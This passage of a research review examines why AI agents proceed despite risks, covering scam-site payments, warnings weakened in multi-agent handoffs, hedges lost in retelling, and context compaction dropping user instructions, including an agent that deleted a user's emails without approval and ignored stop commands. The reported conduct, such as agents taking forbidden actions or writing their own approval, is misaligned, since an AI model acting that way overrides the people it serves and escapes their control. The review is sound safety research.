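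Comparisons between existing models give mixed evidence on whether rewarding completion in training makes agents more likely to proceed despite a risk. In *Just Do It!?*, models trained specifically for computer use were less blindly goal-directed than general ones. In *SEAM*, a warning from the user had little effect on two open-weight computer-use agents. One of them, OpenCUA-32B, made harmful bookings in 82.2% of runs without the warning and 71.6% with it. These models differ in far more than how much their training rewarded completion. A proper test would train two copies of one model, reward only one of them for stopping when it should, and compare them.

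*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that a drive to finish tasks leads agents to act unsafely. The study had 20 models continue partly finished tasks, in some versions that could be completed safely and others that could not. Leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to finish and in 27% to 40% when there was none. For general open-weight models, the ranges were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%. A drive to finish would produce this pattern, but so would inattention, because an agent that never considers the risk can still happen to choose the safe way when there is one.

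The experiments give more support to a second explanation, that an agent treats the danger as one consideration among several and gives it too little weight. *SEAM* changed only where the warning appeared, not its wording, and behaviour changed. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying or sharing details. The sentence gave no information about any particular site, but for the three models tested it reduced deception by 24 percentage points, from about a quarter of runs to about one in a hundred. Completion on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. Telling the agents that payments were real and irreversible reduced deception by only 1 point, so a belief that the money was pretend probably does not explain why they proceeded.

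The warning effect in that test is several times the 5 points that Yang and colleagues measured for a "Low" reliability label on a search result. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but both results are consistent with agents giving more weight to a caution from the user than to one attached to a tool's output. The warning may also have made agents look harder, in which case part of its effect came from agents noticing the risk more often.

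Agents cited the user's request as the reason to continue in 317 of the 354 deceived runs in which they expressed a concern, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Agents that stopped often interpreted the request more narrowly, and in 1,230 of the 1,700 runs in which an agent detected a scam, it stated that the request did not authorise the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Wu and colleagues rightly caution that the reason an agent states may not be the cause of its decision.

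The third explanation, that the written reasoning doesn't drive the action at all, is too strong as a general account. Roy and colleagues come close to it when they describe the reasoning in such cases as running alongside the action without controlling it, but their agents leaked less when voicing suspicion. Extended reasoning also greatly reduced harmful bookings in *SEAM*.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) also reports that reasoning can narrow the gap between judgement and action, in a setting where every task required an external tool. Models sometimes judged correctly that they needed the tool but didn't call it, and sometimes called it after judging that they didn't need it. For the standard version of a large Qwen model, the first mismatch was more common than the second by 42.6 percentage points, but for the reasoning version the difference was only 2.0 points. A missing tool call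 is a simpler problem than a risky payment, because the correct judgement and the user's goal both favour calling the tool.

These results don't establish how much stating a doubt affects whether an agent stops. An obvious scam could cause an agent both to comment on it and to stop, without the comment having any effect. Turning on extended reasoning changes much more than whether the agent states a doubt. Researchers could test the effect of the statement by adding or removing it in otherwise identical reasoning and checking whether the agent's action changes.

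*STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test based on long-running inventory decisions, measures how much agents lose when they recognise a risk but don't act on it. It compares each agent with an ideal reasoner that has the same information, because a comparison with a reasoner that had complete information would also count losses caused by what the agent couldn't have known.

The scam-site figures allow a rough version of that separation. Under the strongest prompt, the overall leak rate of 49.4% implies that agents voiced suspicion in about 55% of sessions. If they had stopped whenever they did, about 30% of all sessions would still have leaked critical data, because the agent never voiced suspicion in those sessions. Roy and colleagues recommend a check on the outgoing submission that does not depend on the agent's reasoning, which could catch leaks with or without voiced suspicion.

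## Warnings passed from one agent to the next

In the scam and booking tests, the same agent saw the danger and took the action. When several agents share a task, the one that finds a problem may not be the one that acts, and the second agent knows only what is in the handoff. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun and colleagues tested whether a problem correctly identified by one agent still stops the next agent from acting.

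### A missing approval that stops nobody

In the paper's main example, a user wants to send a vendor summary outside the company before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares such a document, and no approval exists yet. Three agents handle the request in turn:

1. The reviewer, which can read the full policy, identifies the missing approval as a reason to stop and recommends requesting it.
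2. A second agent writes the handoff. It mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that can follow later and should not hold up the deadline.
3. The executor, which can read the handoff but not the policy, acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

Nobody had granted the approval, and the handoff still showed that it was missing, but the requirement to wait for it was gone. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish semantic availability (the information is still there to read) from operational preservation (it still restricts what the next agent may do). Searching the handoff for the word "approval" would test only semantic availability.

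They describe a binding condition as having four parts: an instruction to stop (here, "do not send"), the unmet requirement (the security review), the person or team that can resolve it (the security team), and a safe alternative (requesting approval).

### How often the condition weakened

The main experiment had 1,296 episodes and six model configurations (five models, one run both with and without extended reasoning). The tasks were invented office requests involving material such as restricted documents, customer data and audit logs. The reviewer identified the condition correctly in every episode, so later failures arose in the handoff or after it. The researchers varied how the second agent wrote the handoff and kept the policy and available actions fixed.

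A condition counted as weakened if the handoff presented it as a caveat, deferred it, or omitted all or important parts of it. The table shows the main results.

| What the second agent did | Episodes | Weakened conditions | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the finding unchanged | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
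| Compressed the record several times | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted the finding into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Compressed the record but kept its fixed fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

These rates come from tests that applied deliberate pressure, so they don't measure how often handoffs go wrong in ordinary work. The paper's results for each model also imply that one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took about 219 of the 272 forbidden actions across its two configurations. GPT-5.4-mini took none, although the condition had weakened in 22.7% of its episodes. In a further test of seven other configurations, the rate of forbidden actions ranged from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both without extended reasoning. Neither test included the strongest current models.

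Extended reasoning did not reliably help. It lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 50.0% to 36.8%, but raised it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 43.1% to 58.3% and for GPT-5.4 from 0% to 17.6%. In *SEAM*, by contrast, reasoning prevented many harmful bookings. The results may differ because *SEAM*'s agents could still read the facts that made a booking dangerous, whereas these executors could not read the policy.

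### Why more damage did not mean more forbidden actions

Repeated compression weakened more conditions than deferring the approval did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This is partly because a handoff can lose enough detail to count as weakened and still make clear that the next agent should stop. Compression that kept the fixed fields weakened 27.8% of conditions but caused no forbidden actions. In a separate comparison of summaries, a light summary weakened 25.0% and also caused none.

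What replaces the lost condition probably matters too. If compression only removes the condition, an executor that finds no clear permission may still choose the cautious option, but deferring the approval can give it a reason to go ahead. In one of the paper's examples, the handoff left an old memory note looking like an authorisation and passed on a vague duty to check without assigning it to anyone.

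Even so, the results don't show that compression is safer than deferral, because the two rates come from different sets of episodes. In the separate comparison of summaries, the two most heavily compressed versions led to forbidden actions 83.3% and 79.2% of the time, though those handoffs also implied that everyone had agreed to deliver. In small tests in AutoGen and LangGraph, two common frameworks for building multi-agent systems, executors took forbidden actions in 11 of 16 episodes with deferral and 13 of 16 with repeated compression. The results more strongly support the finding that a safe final action is weak evidence that the handoff was intact.

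### Repairing the record or checking before the action

The researchers then took 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executor setups. Without repair, the executors took the forbidden action in 85.2% of the 128 runs and recognised the condition in 6.2%. When the researchers inserted all four parts of the condition, forbidden actions fell to 0.0% and recognition rose to 99.2%.

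A related test used newly written handoffs to see which parts of the warning mattered. With nothing added to the handoff, 81.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. Adding only the instruction to stop reduced this to 0.0%. Giving the safe alternative reduced it to 10.9%, and naming who could resolve the problem reduced it to 21.9%. Telling the executor only that approval was missing left it at 73.4%.

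That is less surprising given the executor's instructions. The researchers had told it to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if the handoff contained an explicit reason to stop, and not to let caveats stop it. An executor that reads "approval is missing" as a caveat and sends the document is therefore following its instructions. The experiment is good evidence that a requirement can become a caveat in a handoff, but much weaker evidence that agents disregard caveats without being told to.

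Adding a check at the moment of action also worked. A prompt to look for visible authorisation reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and three stricter checks reduced them to 0.0%. But the handoffs were unchanged, and 95.3% of them still contained a weakened condition. An executor with the check might request approval, but an agent without it that read the same handoff the next day would still find the approval described as a formality. Repairing the handoff also protects agents that read it later.

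The tests did not check whether either remedy made the executor too cautious. The approval or permission was always missing, so an executor that stopped and asked every time would have scored perfectly. A useful follow-up would include episodes in which someone had granted the approval, and count how often the executor held up permitted work.

### What happens to hedges when agents retell a text

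A caveat such as "figure unconfirmed" may disappear as work passes between agents, or the next agent may give it no weight. The next agent can take the caveat into account without stopping work.

Hedges seem to disappear quickly. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed information through chains of 100 retellings by AI agents. Hedged language had a half-life of one retelling, while the claims it qualified often survived. If the losses continued at that rate, only one hedge in eight would survive three retellings. A budget that is "likely to increase" can become one that "will increase" by the end of the chain. Asking the last agent to present the information to a human reader changed very little.

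*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found a similar drift when models paraphrased text repeatedly. In one medical example, the original said there "could be" small pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). Paraphrasing changed this to "may be present" and then to "are present". The paraphrases still scored high on similarity to the original, so a general measure of similarity in meaning can miss the change.

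Both studies concern retelling, and an agent that needs a caveat for its task might preserve it better. But the results suggest that it is risky to rely on a single "may" or "reportedly" to convey doubt through several agents.

### Confidence laundering

Sometimes the first agent never states its doubt, so there is no caveat to pass on. A doubtful result then looks like a checked one, which Shi and colleagues describe as confidence laundering.

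Suppose an agent is choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. In another it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If it always picks the most probable query, it sends the same one both times. In the paper's notation, π stands for the probabilities before the choice and Φ for the step that turns them into one output:

Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) = q₁, even though π₁ ≠ π₂

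Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, shows the loss. It is about 0.33 bits in the confident case and 1.58 bits in the near-tie, almost the maximum for three options. After the choice, only one query remains, so the entropy is zero in both cases.

A later agent that sees only the query cannot tell the two cases apart, because any uncertainty score it calculates from the query alone must be the same for both. It could still discover that the query was poor by gathering new evidence, but it would first need a reason to look.

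The tidy format can discourage checking, because a complete tool call seems ready to run. In one of the paper's invented examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent reports only that Zimmer wrote the music and was born in Germany, so the next agent sees no sign that the question was ambiguous.

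Later steps can make an error harder to find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied chains of agents that analyse company finances. In its example, the first agent gives a company's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, and the second uses the false figure to calculate a yearly increase of 8.3%. The text at the end of a chain may contain only conclusions that depend on the false figure, not the figure itself. Without a check, 60.7% of errors survived to the end, and a final check reduced this only to 58.4%. The results support checking a figure before other agents calculate with it.

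Shi and colleagues also tested several models as later agents, with and without an uncertainty signal attached to the earlier agent's output. Every model was less overconfident with the signal, but a signal that made the models doubt everything could have the same effect. Shuffling the signals, as Zhao and colleagues did with scores, would show whether the models responded to the signals' content.

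### Scores, words and internal states

An agent can pass on its doubt about a result as a number, a description in words, or a copy of part of its model's internal state. Shi and colleagues compared all three using a small model, Qwen-1.5B, which answered questions with web search. They had it answer each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers were spread over many groups, they classed the model as uncertain. A second component then had to work out from what it was passed whether the model had been uncertain.

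With only the answer, this component had an AUROC of 0.618. Adding a score raised it to 0.667, adding a description of the uncertainty to 0.785, and adding the internal state to 0.874. The order fits their objection that a score alone leaves too much out. The test measured how well the component detected uncertainty, not whether an agent made better decisions as a result.

#### How LProp revises an inherited answer

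*LProp* goes a step further and uses the inherited uncertainty to revise an answer. The first agent assigns a probability to each possible answer. The handoff contains these probabilities and, for each answer, a list of numbers derived from the model's internal state (64 in the main configuration). The receiver does not see the first agent's evidence. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network updates the weight of each answer:

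new weightᵢ ∝ [(1 − α)bᵢ + αpᵢ] × exp(ρᵢ)

Here b is the inherited probability of answer i, p is its probability given the new evidence alone, and α sets how much p counts relative to b. The term ρ is a learned adjustment that depends on the internal-state numbers and the new evidence. The weights are then scaled to add up to one, and the receiver chooses the answer with the highest weight.

On one multiple-choice statistics question, the first agent gave the wrong answer, D, a probability of 92% and the right answer, B, only 5%. B's probability rose to 77% after another agent supplied a derivation, and to 87% after that derivation was checked. The researchers picked this case afterwards as an illustration. The method can only recover answers that were on the first agent's list.

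The researchers tested LProp with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four sets of questions. In all eight combinations of model and question set, LProp's answers scored higher than those of the strongest rival method, by 0.3 to 12.1 percentage points. It also used 61% fewer tokens on average than *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, which prompts an agent to reconsider when its confidence is low. Some of LProp's lead in accuracy may come from training, because the researchers trained it on 512 to 4,096 questions for each combination but trained the rival methods only where those methods required it.

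A further test with Qwen3-8B gives more evidence about what to put in a handoff. It varied what the receiver got from the first agent and kept the questions and the new evidence the same. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| What the receiver got | BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | StrategyQA (yes/no questions needing several facts) | MMLU (mathematics) | HotpotQA (questions needing several sources) |
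|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent's answer, before revision | 70.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 47.9% |
| Probabilities only | 78.1% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 47.3% |
| A written summary of up to 128 tokens | 82.5% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Probabilities and internal state (full LProp) | 84.0% | 75.2% | 91.4% | 51.4% |

Across the four sets, the full method produced 203 more correct answers than the first agent. The written summary produced 168 more, or 83% of that gain, and the probabilities alone produced 77 more. The summary's advantage over the probabilities is probably smaller than these totals indicate, because a differently built receiver that also got only probabilities reached 81.9% on BoolQ.

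The summary described the first agent's evidence rather than its doubts. The summary's good results suggest that an agent can correct an inherited answer more easily if it knows what the answer was based on. In the market report, "€14 billion, from a page that marks the figure as unconfirmed" would be more useful than "€14 billion, confidence 0.6".

Written explanations also have practical advantages. LProp needs access to a model's internal state, so it can't be used with models that companies offer only through text or token probabilities. A network trained for one model may need retraining for another, and a person can't read the numbers. For agents from different companies, a written explanation is the realistic choice, even if it uses more tokens and loses some detail.

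Passing on a signal does not ensure that the next agent will use it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that agents in a debate may ignore each other's confidence scores or react to them in the wrong way, even when the scores are well calibrated. It addresses this by training agents both to state their confidence and to respond to the confidence of others. LProp avoids the problem by leaving the revision to a trained network, so its results don't show that an ordinary agent would heed the same uncertainty if a handoff described it.

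### What a handoff record should contain

For a binding condition, the safest record contains all four parts from Sun and colleagues' study, with the instruction to stop in a field of its own. A caveat needs different contents, because the next agent has to decide how much weight to give it. For the heat-pump figure, a useful entry might be:

- **Claim:** European sales last year were €14 billion.
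- **Doubt:** The source marks this figure as unconfirmed, and a trade association gives €9 billion.
- **Sources:** Links to both pages.
- **Next step:** Look for a third source, or report the range.

When one agent passes an uncertainty estimate to another, the estimate has to stay attached to the claim it concerns. Xia and colleagues use the term "structural flattening" for cases in which an uncertainty value is passed on but its link to a particular item is lost. For example, if a table of forty figures has a single score of 0.6 at the top, a forecasting agent that receives it can't tell which figure to check.

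Lin and colleagues point out that even a well-calibrated risk estimate does not determine what an agent should do next. An agent should usually ask the user about an ambiguous request, but search again if its evidence is thin. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to answer chooses a category, such as insufficient evidence or a policy conflict, so that the system can refer the case to the right person. The record of each handoff lists any active policy constraints, and the recipient has to accept the handoff before the tasks are transferred.

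*Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a record for coding agents that take over unfinished work. Its "Remaining uncertainty" field contains a doubt about whether a change preserves existing behaviour. The record also keeps the results of the last test separate from the previous agent's notes, so that the successor can tell an observed failure from an interpretation of it.

A field for uncertainty helps only if the agent filling it in knows what is uncertain. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, each of eight agents played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For four of the six models, the eighth agent did only about as well as a single agent with its full history did after four games.

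Asking for a better-organised note didn't solve the problem. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most marks through its notes, it averaged 1.65 out of 5 with the ordinary request and 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. The average rose to 3.47, with notes of the same length, when each writer could also read the full record of all earlier games. This recovered 70% of the marks GPT-6.1 Sol had lost relative to a single agent with its full history. For GPT-6 Astra, on its own ten worst games, the same change recovered 82%.

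Liu's explanation is that some rules become apparent only from several games, so an agent that has seen one game and a short note doesn't know which observations to pass on. Correct statements that did make it into a note usually lasted, with 87% to 89% of them still correct in the next one. The games tested rules, not caveats, but the same difficulty could affect doubts. A research agent may see nothing odd about €14 billion until another agent finds €9 billion, and by then the first page's note may be gone. Access to the original record would let the second agent connect the two. (The same applies to an agent that repeatedly summarises its own history.)

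Access to the original also matters for any model that checks the executor's decisions. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) includes a design in which a checker compares each proposed decision with the handoff. If the checker flags a violation, the system gets one attempt at repair. If the checker flags a violation again, the system takes no decision. The checker can catch an executor that ignores a requirement stated in the handoff. But if the handoff has already changed "do not send without approval" to "approval is a formality", the checker needs the original policy to detect the error.

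## Instructions lost when an agent summarises its history: the deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an AI agent had raced through deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users connect to their email, calendar and other accounts. Her post drew nearly 10 million views. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that it became a topic on the main stage of that year's Mobile World Congress.

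Yue had tried the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw was archiving old email in other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes her screenshots, in which the agent planned to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from a list of emails to keep. She told it to stop several times, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. It is unclear how many emails were deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete them.

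Yue said her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that this lost her original instruction. This is plausible, but it is her own diagnosis, and she said part of the cause still puzzled her. Before the incident she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored new commands to stop. The model may not have received them yet. In the usual loop that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the harness takes in a new user message only after the model replies without requesting a tool. If OpenClaw worked this way, Yue's commands would have waited in a queue while the deletions continued.

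### How a summary replaces the history

When the emails an agent has read fill most of its context window, often 90% to 95%, the harness pauses the task and asks for a summary. Some harnesses do this earlier because models reason less well as their input grows. The agent then resumes with a new history containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue.

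In *Lost in Context Compaction*, summaries of 100,000-token histories were only about 350 to 860 tokens long. A summary that short has to fit the user's instructions alongside the state of the task.

The system prompt is not part of this competition because the harness copies it over unchanged. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents workplace rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then compacted the history and asked for something the rule forbade. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system prompt, but it increased them by 50 percentage points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. After the inbox incident, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved her instruction to memory as a hard rule. Chen's results suggest that this offers little protection unless the harness reloads the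 memory after each compaction.

### Reconstructing the deletion

*Lost in Context Compaction* tested an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a purpose-built inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The agent was asked to suggest deletions and not to act until told. The harness summarised the history once it passed 100,000 tokens, using the same summary prompt as OpenClaw. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Continue", but never approved a deletion.

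In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. One summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. What replaces a lost condition can matter as much as the loss, as with the handoffs between agents in Sun and colleagues' study.

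The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases. Five of the summaries included the instruction. Agents deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that continued from those five (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The difference is large, but it comes from few summaries and one model.

Another weakness of the comparison with the period before compaction is that the agent was still reading the inbox then, so it had less reason to start deleting. The researchers ran a better test by restating the instruction in the first message after compaction and keeping everything else the same. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction probably accounts for more than half of the original 30.

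The remaining 13 show that restoring the lost instruction doesn't always prevent unapproved deletions. In one session, the agent wrote its own approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, eventually deleting eight emails.

### How often instructions survive

The same paper tests compaction more widely. The researchers inserted one of 15 instructions, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" or a request for metric units, into the first user message of long histories. The histories covered work with tools, web research and ordinary chat, with 50 for each. A judge model checked whether the summary still contained the instruction. The judge agreed with a human on all 50 sampled summaries.

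On average, 17% of the instructions survived. The table shows some of the variation behind that figure.

| Model and prompt used for the summary | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
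| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini retained more than the other models even though its histories were longer, at 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000. The average also includes two methods that don't use a language model to write the summary and preserved almost nothing. Without these methods, the average would be about 23%.

Anthropic's prompt calls for anything that would help the agent continue, including the state of the task and the next steps. OpenClaw's has seven fixed headings, one of them for the user's constraints and preferences. That heading helped in tool use and research, but not in chat.

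The chat results may exaggerate the problem. Each chat history combined about 128 separate conversations, so a model could reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as finished, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". But instructions also disappeared from histories the researchers had not altered. No method preserved more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues.

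#### Length, position and wording

The best methods preserved about 90% of instructions in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, and retention fell as the histories grew. The summaries stayed about the same length, so each had to cover up to ten times as much material.

An instruction's position in the history also made a large difference. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, summaries of tool-use histories kept 36% of instructions that came at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. The researchers attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes after the history. The results of halving the history support this explanation, since retention rose by 23 points for instructions at the start but by only 1 point for those at the end, where the distance hardly changed.

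Users can make an instruction slightly more likely to survive summarisation. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% for the same model and prompt, and from 9.1% to 22.0% with Anthropic's prompt. Stating that the instruction applied for the rest of the session helped almost as much, but combining the two added little more. In a test on chats, repeating an instruction in up to ten places helped, but the benefit levelled off at around 30 repetitions.

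### Effective retention

A summary can contain an instruction that the agent then ignores, and an agent can comply by chance with an instruction it never saw. The researchers therefore also measured behaviour. After each compaction, they gave a model a request with two possible responses, only one of which followed the instruction. They define effective retention as:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the instruction) ÷ (compliance with the instruction restated − compliance without the instruction)

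For example, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response 46.1% of the time in tool-use histories that never contained the instruction. The rate was 58.5% after compaction with Anthropic's prompt and 98.3% when the instruction was restated after the summary. Effective retention is therefore (58.5 − 46.1) ÷ (98.3 − 46.1), or about 24%. The 58.5% rate alone overstates retention because the model would have chosen most of those compliant responses without the instruction.

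Compaction is not the only cause of low compliance, because models can also neglect text that is still in their context. When the model had the full history, with the instruction still at the start, it complied 65.1% of the time.

Effective retention was between 0% and 28% for every method the researchers could score this way. The result was worse when they repeated part of the test with an agent that could write freely and call tools. Compliance was 27.8% without the instruction, 31.8% after compaction and 99.7% with the instruction restated, which gives an effective retention of 5.5%.

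### Keeping instructions outside the summary

In the chat histories, telling the summarising model to preserve every lasting instruction helped, but most instructions were still lost. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

A separate extractor worked better. This small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions meant to last, and adds any it finds to a list. The harness stores the list outside the history and attaches it after every summary. The list contained 93.7% of these instructions in tool use, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

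The extractor has an easier task than the summariser because it reads one message at a time, close to the question it has to answer, and doesn't have to balance keeping instructions against recording the state of the task. The list also isn't repeatedly summarised. But a deployed version would need to remove instructions as well as add them. If Yue had later approved the deletions, a list that still contained "don't action until I tell you to" could have stopped the agent from doing what she wanted.

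Chen tested a simpler version, in which the harness reinserted the original rule after each compaction. In the main experiment, this reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. This version works only if the rules have already been identified, a step that the extractor automates.

### Frontier models keep their scores and lose their rules

Most of the models in *Lost in Context Compaction* are small. Salle and colleagues tested stronger models, which newer ones have since replaced. Their three demanding benchmarks ask agents to replicate machine-learning papers, rebuild a program from its executable file, or train a small language model. They varied the number of summaries per run, from fewer than two on average to as many as 28, by changing when the harness compacted the history.

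The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex has a smaller window, and its score on one benchmark fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with frequent compaction. It is also an older model, so the smaller window may not explain the drop.

The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted all three from 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never omitted all three. Scoring only the finished program would not reveal these omissions.

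Salle and colleagues found that 81% of 269 constraints from real coding sessions survived summarisation, far above the 28.6% maximum for the software issues in *Lost in Context Compaction*. However, their judge accepted constraints that the summary clearly implied, while the other study counted only stated instructions. Over a third of the 269 constraints also described features to build, which summaries tend to preserve, and the two studies used different models to write the summaries.

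### Whether lost rules lead to violations

To find out whether agents behaved differently when rules were missing from the summary, Salle and colleagues looked at what agents did between one summary and the next, excluding runs in which an agent had broken a rule before the first summary. Agents broke missing rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and rules still in the summary in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 missing rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 surviving ones (19%).

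Both results point towards more violations after a rule is lost, but neither is strong evidence. Even if missing rules made no difference, gaps at least this large would appear by chance roughly 30% of the time, so Salle and colleagues do not claim that losing a rule causes violations. Agents can also break rules they still have. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, the first violation came before any compaction.

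Chen found a much larger effect. Across seven models and nine workplace tasks, agents never broke a rule while they had the full history containing it. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time. Rates ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time. Measured against that baseline, about 36% of the rule's effect survived compaction ((47 − 30) ÷ 47).

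A smaller experiment with GLM-5.1 comes closest to isolating the cause. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule when given a longer history without compaction, but that history was only 5,900 tokens.

Chen then had three models write summaries for one another. With GLM-5.1's summaries, the three agents broke the rules in 7% to 13% of runs. With DeepSeek's summaries, the range was 33% to 93%, and GLM-5.1 broke them in 53% of runs. GLM-5.1's good record therefore came largely from the summaries it wrote rather than from greater caution when acting. Each combination had only 15 runs, but the differences are large. A company that uses a cheap model for summaries may make an otherwise careful agent more likely to break rules.

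The tasks probably explain most of the disagreement between the two studies. Chen's agents received a request for the forbidden action soon after the compaction, so a missing rule always mattered. An agent rebuilding a program may go through many summaries without any reason to use the internet. Chen also made the summaries very short. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. Chen's figures better describe the risk when an agent needs a rule after a harsh compaction than the rate in ordinary work.

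Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break general safety rules even without being instructed to follow them. Yue's instruction was like the company-specific rules, because deleting old email is normal for an assistant and only her message made it wrong.

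### Why goals survive and prohibitions do not

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. An agent must know that it is sorting an inbox to continue, but it can still proceed, wrongly, if the summary omits the instruction to wait for approval. Salle and colleagues requested constraints in their summary prompt, but this did not overcome the tendency.

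Goals also leave more traces than prohibitions, which usually leave none when the agent obeys them. After a compaction, an agent can reread a half-built program and see what it was building. If it has deleted no emails, nothing in the inbox shows that it was supposed to wait. In the software issues that *Lost in Context Compaction* examined, agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked, and retention was higher for most methods than in the histories with inserted instructions.

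In the real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how the agent should behave much more often than instructions about what it should produce. They lost 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change and 35.9% of instructions about how to work, but only 6.2% of the features to build. Negative wording cannot fully explain the difference, because many of the instructions about how to work were positive, such as a request to pause for review between phases. Position cannot be the main reason either, because users usually state the goal and the prohibition in the same early message.

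### What this means for caveats

None of the three studies tested caveats, but the reasoning above suggests that a note such as "figure unconfirmed" is likely to be lost when an agent summarises its history. The agent can finish a market report without the caveat, and a reader will not be able to tell from the text that it is missing.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested whether summaries preserve small facts. They put a list of 15,000 items into a history and told Anthropic's compaction service that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. The answers after compaction were little better than guesses, and a control experiment traced the errors to compaction. A simple data structure the same size as the summary did substantially better, so lack of space was not the only reason. A market report has far fewer caveats than that, but one with several hundred figures,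 each with its own source and note, also depends on many small details that a short summary may blur or omit.

The extractor as it stands would miss the note on heat-pump sales, because it reads only user messages and the note arrives in a tool return. The research histories had one user message in about 310 turns, which is why extraction took only 0.03 seconds. A version that looked for caveats would have to read nearly the whole history.

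It may take less effort to have the agent write each figure and its note to a file when it first finds the figure. In Salle and colleagues' study, agents recovered well from compaction when their work was on disk. The file would have to be one the agent needs anyway, such as the table of figures for the report. Scores did not improve when the harness only saved a copy of the full history and gave the agent its location.

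## Warnings that remain in a long context among other demands

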